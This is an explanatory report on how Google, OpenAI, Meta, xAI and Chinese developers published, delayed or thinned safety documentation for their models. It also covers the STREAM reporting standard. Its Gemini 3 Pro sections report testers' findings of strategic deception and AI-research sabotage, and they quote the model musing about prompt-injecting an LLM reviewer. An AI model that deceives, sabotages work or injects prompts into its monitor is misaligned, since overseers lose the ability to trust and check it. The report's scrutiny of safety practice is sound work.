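The letter describes a "minimal" card that appeared a month after the release, but does not mention the expanded card or the June report. By August, Google had published its results on dangerous capabilities and a summary of the external tests. The complaint about delay was still justified, but the letter gives the impression that Google had published much less than it had.

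Press coverage of the letter introduced two further errors. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, as does TIME, but the UK government's announcement of the commitments is dated 21 May 2024. Nolan also writes that the longer report appeared in late June, months after Google released the full version. The report is dated 17 June, the day Google announced general availability. The Decoder had earlier described an updated 2.5 Pro as a preview, with a stable version due in the coming weeks. The report came months after the public could first use the model, but it was not late by the schedule Google set in April.

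### Whether Google broke its commitments

The letter's charge about testing is the weakest. Google promised in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model. It says it ran internal tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise. Google also promised to consider evaluations by independent testers, but only "as appropriate", a qualification that PauseAI UK includes in the letter. Giving AISI the model after the release does not clearly break that promise, though it defeats much of the purpose of such an evaluation because the institute can no longer influence the decision to release.

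The charge about outside testers is stronger. Companies promised to explain how external actors such as governments are involved in assessing risk, "if at all". Under that wording, a company that involves no government should say so. Google did not answer a direct question about this in April. In the June report it mentioned an unnamed government body among the outside groups it works with on its most capable models, and it confirmed AISI's role only in August. Declining to answer while people are already using the model is not transparent in any ordinary sense, though Google could argue that the promise has no deadline and does not require names.

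The White House commitments provide a more exact test of the documents themselves, and they covered Gemini 2.5 Pro more clearly than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google claimed that 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would put it ahead of both the 2023 frontier and the frontier at its release. The scores in the April card are more mixed, but Nolan and Kahn also thought the model was almost certainly in scope.

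Those commitments list four things that a report should include. Google described the model's limitations in the short card of 16 April and published its dangerous capability evaluations on 28 April. The technical report of 17 June added the other two, a discussion of fairness and bias and the results of adversarial testing. Google took 84 days to publish everything on the list, and published none of it in the first 22. It broke the commitment if a report is due when the public can first use a model, but met it on the last possible day if the report is due at general availability.

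## Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: model cards and separate safety reports

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day it released the model to the public. That month it also published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities. It had promised a report of this kind in April, but then merged it into the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google does not seem to have published a technical report for Gemini 3 or any later model, as it did for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5.

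| Model | Release | Model card | Days from release to card | Safety report | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | November 2025 | Not found |
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 | None; Google relies on the 3 Pro report | Not found |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Not found | Not found |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 (day not found) | 19 May 2026 | 18 at most | Not found | Not found |
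| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0 | Promised "shortly"; not found | Not found |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | Not found | Not found |
| 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (restricted access) | 13 October 2026 | 13 at most | Not found | Not found |

The card dates come from Google DeepMind's list, which shows when Google last updated each card. Each card was first published on or before that date, so a card whose date matches the release day was public that day. This establishes the timing for five of the seven models. For Gemini 4 Argon, the list shows only that a card existed by 13 October. Google may have published a first version with the announcement and revised it later.

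The Gemini 3 Pro card also came out while the model was still a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), published a month later, still calls the tested model "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". Earlier that year, Google had defended the late card for 2.5 Pro by pointing to the model's experimental status. The new documents don't explain why Google changed its practice. Criticism of the 2.5 release probably contributed, and new legal duties may have too.

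### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 26 pages long. It covers the four fields in version 3 of the company's framework and adds misalignment as an exploratory fifth.

| Field | Main result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and sometimes usable information, but too little detail to help attackers with modest resources much | Not reached |
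| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 simulated whole attacks | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments, but no more than 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| AI research | About double the 2.5 models' score on two of five tasks | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Passed 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | None stated |

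Google concluded that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL) and was acceptable to release.

The cybersecurity results show how quickly a test can become too easy. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of the 11, it found an easier route that the testers had not intended, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without it. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a longer step limit and a web search tool that the older models lacked, but fewer attempts (75, against 100 for 2.5 Pro).

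The old test can measure little further progress, so the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the cyber CCL depends on a new one. Each of the new test's 13 challenges simulates a whole attack, in which the model may have to scout a target, break in, map the network and then break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges. Google called these results preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each challenge, so readers cannot tell whether it nearly succeeded or failed early.

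The absence of a weapons alert for Gemini 3 Pro depends partly on a change in Google's standard. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a biology test about cloning and about as well on a virology test. But Google had revised its framework in September 2025 to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone, and under the new standard Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold. Google disclosed this and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, but outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the threshold under the old standard.

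Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Such a trial tests whether models help novices in the laboratory more directly than a written test does. But Google left the trial's figures out of the report, and the trial did not include Gemini 3 Pro.

To test for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot that Google had told to persuade them on an issue, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether their opinions had changed and whether they would donate money or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. In separate tests, 3 Pro used manipulative techniques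 more often than 2.5 Pro, even when Google had only asked it to help someone reach a decision.

### External testers and transcripts

Outside groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google says their findings informed its decision on the CCLs. This is a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the external tests came too late to inform the first release. The testers of Gemini 3 Pro reported that:

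- help with chemical and biological weapons might save trained people time, but was of little or even negative use to others;
- the potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear weapons was "moderate", the second of four grades;
- the model was faster than people at some simple hacking tasks but struggled with hard ones;
- overtly harmful answers were rare across about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy;
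- the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but did not succeed consistently in complex, multi-step sabotage;
- it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

The finding on deception is the most worrying. Google's experts accepted that deception could affect people who use the model as an agent, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning holds only while those abilities stay weak.

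Google does not name any of the testers, and the phrase "third party evaluator(s)" does not show whether there was more than one. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found this disappointing and argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. Google had named some of its Gemini 2.5 testers when TIME asked, so testers' names do not always have to be kept secret.

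Google was more open than before in printing extracts from the model's working notes. It searched the notes for sandbagging and found none, but the extracts show cases where the model recognised an artificial setting. In a test of whether it could break rules unnoticed, Gemini 3 Pro wrote, "Maybe the 'reviewer' is an LLM that I can prompt-inject?" Outside researchers can interpret an extract like this for themselves, which they cannot do with a score of 1 out of 4.

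### What became of the technical report

In the August 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google compared technical reports to academic papers and referred readers who wanted more detail to the Gemini 2.5 report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has no such passage. Google writes that the card contains more essential information than its predecessors, and hopes that the extra detail on training data, distribution and intended uses will help developers. The card contains no fuller explanation of the new arrangement. The academic citations in its paragraph on architecture link to the bibliography of the Gemini 2.5 report, which suggests that Google had no newer report to link to.

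Google has moved on to Gemini 4 without publishing a technical report on Gemini 3, and in practice it seems to have abandoned its promise of one report per family. A Gemini 3 report could still appear, since Google has not announced that it has stopped writing technical reports.

| Subject | Where Google covers it for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Architecture | One paragraph in the card |
| Training data | Types and sources in the card, without quantities |
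| Training hardware | The card mentions Google's TPU chips, but not which generation or how many |
| Benchmark scores | The card, with methods on a separate web page |
| Dangerous capabilities | Summary in the card, details in the safety report |
| External testing | The safety report |
| Success rates of prompt injection | Not found |
| Memorization rates | Not found |
| Tests for unfair bias | Not found |

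Little information about architecture has been lost. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts model and attributes part of its improvement to design changes, which it does not describe. The model card describes the training data more fully than earlier cards did. The data includes licensed material, data from users of Google's products, and AI-generated synthetic data.

The missing test results are a greater loss. Google published how often prompt injection attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5, but for Gemini 3 Pro it lists only its defences. It also gives no memorization rates for Gemini 3 Pro, and outsiders cannot fully measure those themselves.

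The White House commitments also call for a discussion of fairness and bias, which Google included in the Gemini 2.5 technical report. The Gemini 3 Pro card has a rule against hate speech, and the safety report covers extremism and democratic harms, but neither contains a test of whether the model treats groups of people differently.

The model cards still include content-safety results, and still give them as changes from an earlier model without the underlying rates. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of breaking the rules was 10.4 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's in text but 3.1 points higher when people asked about images. Google reviewed the flagged cases and found that most were false alarms or not serious.

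The safety report contains one training detail that would once have belonged in a technical report. Google DeepMind says it rewarded Gemini 3 Pro for keeping its chain of thought short but, "with some minor exceptions", did not let the content of the chain of thought affect the model's other rewards. Rewarding a model for a harmless-looking chain of thought could teach it to hide its real reasoning. Google DeepMind also found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output.

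### Later models and borrowed results

Google ran a full set of dangerous capability tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 but did not publish a separate report. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), briefly summarizes the results in a table and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details, although that report is about a different model. Gemini 3.1 Pro again crossed the cyber alert threshold, but the summary gives no cyber scores. Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests but given readers only a quick summary.

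In the table's AI research results, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a scale where 1 equals a good human solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be above 1.27. In November, Google had described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the threshold without stating that its average was already above the human standard.

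Safety assessments of the smaller Flash models mostly rely on a larger model's results. This was easy to justify for Gemini 3 Flash because Google considered it less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no CCL and had a detailed report.

In July 2026 an observer correctly noted that Google had published a 26-page safety report for Gemini 3 but nothing comparable for Gemini 3.5. Late that month, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) had been public since May. In two short paragraphs on dangerous capabilities, Google argued that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant fields compared with 3.1 Pro, and so was unlikely to reach a critical capability level (CCL). Because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, Google ran extra cyber tests.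 It reported that the model was below the CCL but gave no scores.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) applies the same argument to the next model. It calls 3.1 Pro Google's "most generally capable model", yet 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results in the card's benchmark table. On a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%, and AI research is one of the fields in Google's framework. Google had tested 3.1 Pro mainly in its Deep Think mode, which spends longer on each problem. Even so, a gain that large seems a good reason to repeat the AI research tests, and Google does not mention doing so.

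About three weeks later, Google gave a Flash model a full assessment of its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no CCL but crossed the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still judged the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details.

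The earlier inference about 3.6 Flash may well have been right, since even 3.7 Flash stayed below the CCLs. But Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and without direct tests of the older model, nobody outside Google can tell whether it too would have crossed the weapons threshold. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* announced that the company's personal agent, available in more than 160 countries, would start using the model that day, although the full safety report had not yet been published.

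Google then relied on the 3.7 Flash results to clear 3.8 Flash. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind argued that the new model had no material increase in the relevant abilities and was therefore unlikely to reach a CCL. This is plausible because the two releases were only 20 days apart. However, 3.7 Flash had already crossed two alert thresholds, so the conclusion depended more on Google's judgment that little had changed. Google mentioned extra cyber tests for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, but not for 3.8 Flash. It reported that rule violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 percentage points, which it called a slight regression.

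The cards also refer readers to earlier cards for architecture and training data. A developer who wants to know what data went into 3.8 Flash has to go from its card to those for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash, and finally to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That last card describes the data for a model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google gives March 2026 as the cutoff for 3.8 Flash, at least in some fields, so the description cannot cover the newer material.

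### Gemini 4

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch but soon widened it. Google Cloud's *Google models* lists the model as generally available, alongside a version for defensive cybersecurity that only approved customers can use. This arrangement suggests that Google takes Argon's hacking ability seriously, but it does not replace a published test result.

Another version of Google Cloud's *Google models* also lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen as generally available. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, with entries up to 5 November 2026, has none for these three. The cards may not be late, because the Cloud list is undated and the models may have come out after the list of cards. Google's descriptions of Carbon and Argon are identical, so Carbon may be Argon under a new name.

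## Late, thin and missing reports at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Like Google, other developers fell behind in documenting their releases in 2025. OpenAI published one system card more than three weeks after the product and decided not to write one for another release. Meta published a model card that critics found too brief. Elon Musk's xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, released its flagship model without a card and published one later.

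| Model | Release | Document | Days from release to document | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February | 23 | None stated |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Model card, public by 9 April | 4 at most | None found |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card, last updated 20 August | 42 at most | None found |

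Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first was lowering safety standards across the industry. That pressure may explain the general decline in reporting, but the four cases differ a good deal in how much the public lost.

### Deep Research

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it for ChatGPT Pro subscribers with the post *Introducing deep research* (2025). OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out 23 days later. On the same day, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted, OpenAI opened the tool to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month rather than the $200 for Pro.

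OpenAI seems to have timed the card for the wider release, much as Google timed its reports for the end of the experimental stage. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had used the time before widening access for more human and automated testing of some risks, but also that it had run a final round of dangerous capability tests before the launch. It therefore probably had most of the important results on 2 February, and could have published them then and added the rest later.

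Pro users would have had good reason to read them. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk in all four categories it tracked, the first time it had given a model that rating in cybersecurity. Its rules still allowed it to release the model. The card also covers privacy, because the tool can gather scattered facts about a person. On 55 handwritten prompts about personal data, the model followed OpenAI's policy 69% of the time without the added protections and 96% with them. One outside tester used the tool to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

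Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that such failures to publish reports alongside releases were "particularly disappointing", because the companies had volunteered to write them. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's case was the mildest of the four, because the company had done most of the testing, the first users were a small group, and the card was detailed when it came.

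### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and did not plan to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), that the model "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers, and a smaller version for everyone. According to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's head of safety systems then repeated that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and described its safety considerations as substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

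The argument is reasonable in outline. If a developer has tested a stronger model, published the results and judged the model safe enough to release, a weaker model with the same safeguards should not help anyone cause severe harm that the stronger one could not. Repeating all the dangerous capability tests would take time, and the public would learn little from them. Google relies on similar reasoning for its smaller Flash models, though it explains this in a model card.

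The conclusion follows only if the new model is weaker in every dangerous field, not just on average. The public must also be able to see the stronger model's results, and the new model must behave at least as well as the stronger one in similar uses.

GPT-4.1 was probably weaker than the best models of the time. *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. This was well below the scores Google published the same week for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding was GPT-4.1's main selling point, so it is unlikely to have led in much else. OpenAI had just published dangerous capability results for Deep Research, which runs on an early version of o3, a stronger model. Readers could have used those results as a rough upper limit on GPT-4.1's dangerous capabilities.

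It is less clear whether OpenAI had promised a report. GPT-4.1 fell outside the Seoul commitments because it did not match the best models. Whether the White House commitments covered it again depends on what the "current" frontier means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was in scope, since it was a clear improvement even on GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor. OpenAI's answer holds only if the frontier moves with each release. On that reading, a developer can keep releasing better models without reports as long as a stronger model is already on the market.

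The argument is weakest on behaviour. Much of a system card deals with whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists hidden instructions and avoids guessing when it lacks the information, and its general ability doesn't settle any of this. For example, the Deep Research card reports a stereotyping test in which some questions are ambiguous and the right answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4o got 97% of these right, while the more capable Deep Research model got 63%. Good results from a stronger model therefore can't show that a weaker one behaves well.

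GPT-4.1 could also take in up to 1 million tokens, far more than OpenAI's earlier models. A longer context window gives attackers more opportunities, though it does not make a model better at designing a pathogen. An agent that reads a whole code repository takes in much more text written by strangers than one that reads a single file, any of which may contain hidden instructions. Attackers also have room for more elaborate prompts. OpenAI's earlier tests used models with shorter windows, so they could not show how well GPT-4.1 would resist these attacks. This justifies a few new tests of prompt injection and jailbreaks, but does not by itself justify a hundred-page report.

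OpenAI first released GPT-4.1 for software developers, and a month later it was offering versions of the model to the general public in ChatGPT. It gave the same reason both times, although the second audience was much larger and knew less about the model's limits.

Two independent teams soon found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT 4.1*. The Oxford researcher Owain Evans led one team, and the other was at SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Evans's team had first fine-tuned the models on insecure code, which few customers would do, so its finding reveals little about the model in ordinary use. The tests in a standard system card might not have detected the problem. But OpenAI had compared Deep Research with GPT-4o on refusals and jailbreaks two months earlier, and the same comparison for GPT-4.1 would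 have shown customers whether the new model was generally easier to misuse.

Mowshowitz, who liked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, wrote that he hated the precedent. His worry seems justified. The argument supports skipping new dangerous capability tests, provided the developer explains which earlier results it relies on, but not leaving out the whole card. A few pages comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o and pointing to the Deep Research results would have been enough.

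OpenAI opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 and promised to publish internal test results more often, which partly addresses the problem of late, thin and missing reports. It retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but, according to its *Model Release Notes*, left the model available to developers at that time.

OpenAI's practice with its main models is now much better. It published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model in September 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of developers' cards, lists nine for OpenAI, from o3 in April 2025 to Astra. By December 2026 the GPT-6 family also included Sol 6.2, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Astra's card doesn't show whether OpenAI still exempts models below the frontier, which depends on whether it publishes cards for the less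 capable members of a family.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, while a larger one was still in training. It published their weights, so anyone could download, run and modify them. Meta also published a model card, either at release or within days. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that the card had been criticized for being too short and lacking detail.

Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Kilo's *Llama 4*, a blog post from a company that makes coding tools, called this the most important thing about the release and complained that Meta had disclosed only that the architecture was a mixture of experts. That is a slight overstatement, because the smaller model's full name, used in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives the number of active parameters (17 billion) and experts (16), and the published code and weights contain the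 rest of the design. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, later assembled an account of the models from public material. It warned readers to keep Meta's marketing claims, such as a high leaderboard score for an "experimental chat" version of Maverick, apart from the benchmark tables in the model card.

The card was quite informative about where the training data came from. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores companies item by item, gave Meta credit for naming its sources: public and licensed data, public posts on Instagram and Facebook, and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. OpenAI's description of Astra's data as "diverse datasets" is less informative.

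The card gave little detail on safety. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta named three critical risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks. It described regular red-teaming and early work with experts, but gave no scores for these risks. The omission is more serious because Meta published the model's weights. Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and they can remove its safeguards, so the model's raw ability matters more than it would if the model stayed on a company's servers. Outsiders can run their own tests on open weights, but only after the release.

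Meta does not seem to have explained why the card was so short. An executive who has since left the company did respond to a related accusation, that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions, calling it "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). Kilo's post suggested that a detailed paper on training and methods might have eased the suspicion. Publishing the weights could not ease it, because weights do not reveal which documents a developer trained on.

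Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. Fortune's report on the launch (2026) mentions extensive safety evaluations. In a post on its testing, Meta promised a different kind of report from its earlier ones, called Safety & Preparedness Reports, which would set out its risk assessments, its results, its reasons for deploying a model and where its tests had fallen short. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and presents the evidence Meta used in deciding to launch. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for a model deployed within its own assistant. It is unclear whether the report was ready on launch day.

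Meta released the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 100 pages and includes interviews with the model about its own training. Free Systems lists further cards for Muse Spark 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September.

### Grok 4

xAI did not publish a card with Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4* gives the release date as 9 July 2025, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that there was still no card on 17 July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "last updated" and the date 20 August. The first version therefore appeared somewhere between eight and 42 days after the release. xAI does not explain the delay in the card.

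The critics included Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI. He called xAI's conduct irresponsible and said that without a card nobody could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. OpenAI competes with xAI and had skipped a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier, but his complaint was still correct. It was also stronger than any criticism of GPT-4.1's missing card, because xAI itself described Grok 4 as pushing the frontier.

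When the card came, it reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology troubleshooting test through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the consumer version, while human experts averaged 22.1%. xAI used only the questions without pictures, so the comparison with experts is loose, but it described the model's biology skills as significantly above theirs. It had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

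xAI's evidence for that judgment was a very low rate of harmful answers. It put thousands of harmful requests to the model in several languages, and the model answered at most about 1% of them, even when testers tried to get round the safeguards. But xAI relied heavily on instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, and wrote that they greatly reduced harmful answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that xAI had apparently added its instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, the figures describe a safer product than the one people used in July. xAI gave no figures for the model without the instructions, so the late card cannot show how Grok 4 handled dangerous requests in its first weeks.

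Other parts were thin. The account of training was a single paragraph with no quantities. xAI said that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at complete cyberattacks, citing "third-party testing" without naming the tester. It also didn't compare Grok 4 with any rival model. Microsoft did, and found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it evaluated and sold directly to its cloud customers, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting jailbreaks.

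xAI had also set itself a generous standard. Under the framework it published in August 2025, a model could be dishonest in just under half of the cases on a test called MASK, which puts pressure on models to lie. Grok 4 was dishonest in 43% and passed. The LessWrong post called such thresholds nearly meaningless. Within weeks, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI released a coding model that violated the framework's terms.

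xAI has published cards much more regularly since then. It released the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, then revised its framework to comply with a new California law (xAI, 2025). The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April 2026 and has sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, partly relapsed with Grok 4.5. It released the model on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. Although the delay was short, every user of the coding tool Cursor had access to the model by the date of the card. The emphasis had also shifted toward capabilities. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail them, and the card puts tests of coding and office work before tests of safety.

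The card is fuller than the one for Grok 4, with 22 pages and comparisons with rival models on many tests, but its biology section is hard to interpret. SpaceXAI called the model's knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test and 87.0% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, well above OpenAI's thresholds of 31% and 54% for what appear to be the same tests. The companies may have run the tests differently, and SpaceXAI may have had good reasons for a higher threshold, but it did not explain in the card why it judged the model sub-threshold despite these scores.

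SpaceXAI was quicker to publish a model card for its next model, Grok 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the model's release on 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* was online by the following day. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 11 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that Musk planned a "soft rollout" to some users that week, without a date for general release. A staged launch like that would again make it unclear when a card is due.

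### Chinese developers

The largest reporting gap on record in 2026 is in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. It did not count general statements that a company had tested or trained a model for safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found qualifying results for 31 models, only nine of which had them at or before launch.

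These percentages probably make the leading models look worse than they are. They weight every release equally, include years when few companies anywhere published safety results, and come with no American figure for comparison. The companies may also have run tests they kept private. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, which is more telling than the percentages.

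Some of these companies do document other aspects of their models. Free Systems lists cards for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both from the summer of 2026. The Seoul commitments, which Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed, do not explicitly require dangerous capability results. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a long technical paper and follow the wording of the commitments, but still leave outsiders not knowing whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

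## How fully published reports describe their tests

A company can publish a long report on time and still leave readers unable to check its conclusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gives results for a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) pointed out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers can't tell whether the test asks a model to recall facts or to reason and plan, so they don't know what a high score would mean.

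*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address gaps like this. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Most of its eight authors work at METR, at SecureBio, which wrote the virology test that several developers use, or at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

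### How STREAM works

The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test concerns, the scores that would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and how the graders worked |
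| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human experts' scores and how they took the test, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

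Some criteria are alternatives. A developer that uses human graders, for example, does not have to answer the questions about automated ones.

A report earns half a point on a criterion if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the additional ones. For example, a developer must at least state how many questions the model answered. If it used only part of a longer test, it must also give the original length and explain how it chose the questions to earn the full point. Assessors score the first five groups of criteria separately for each test and the sixth once for the whole report.

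Information counts only if it appears in the report itself. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have the evidence in one place, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. Google would therefore lose points for its habit of referring readers to earlier documents.

STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, so a poor test could get full marks, but the description would let outsiders see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion.

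### One criterion applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a chart of the model's scores on six sets of chemical and biological questions. Google compared these scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts.

Two STREAM criteria apply when a developer leaves out human scores. The developer should explain the omission, for example by citing high cost, legal limits, or a test on which weaker models already far exceed experts. It should also give another way to interpret the result. The developer of a less capable model can compare it with a stronger one from another company. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the frontier, so Google would have needed another method, such as surveying experts on which scores should cause concern.

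A comparison with Google's own weaker models shows that the new model is better than the old ones, but not whether it is good enough to be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of a ratchet effect, in which each model looks like a modest step up from the last while the series reaches a worrying level.

Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart to include experts' scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because Google had it pick one answer to each question while the experts had to find every correct one. Even so, readers can learn much more about the model's ability from the new chart than from Google's, and Google could have added the experts' scores with almost no extra work.

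### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the whole standard to three reports: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available. For Google, they used the 27 June 2025 version of the model card, not the technical report, so details that appeared only in the technical report would not have counted.

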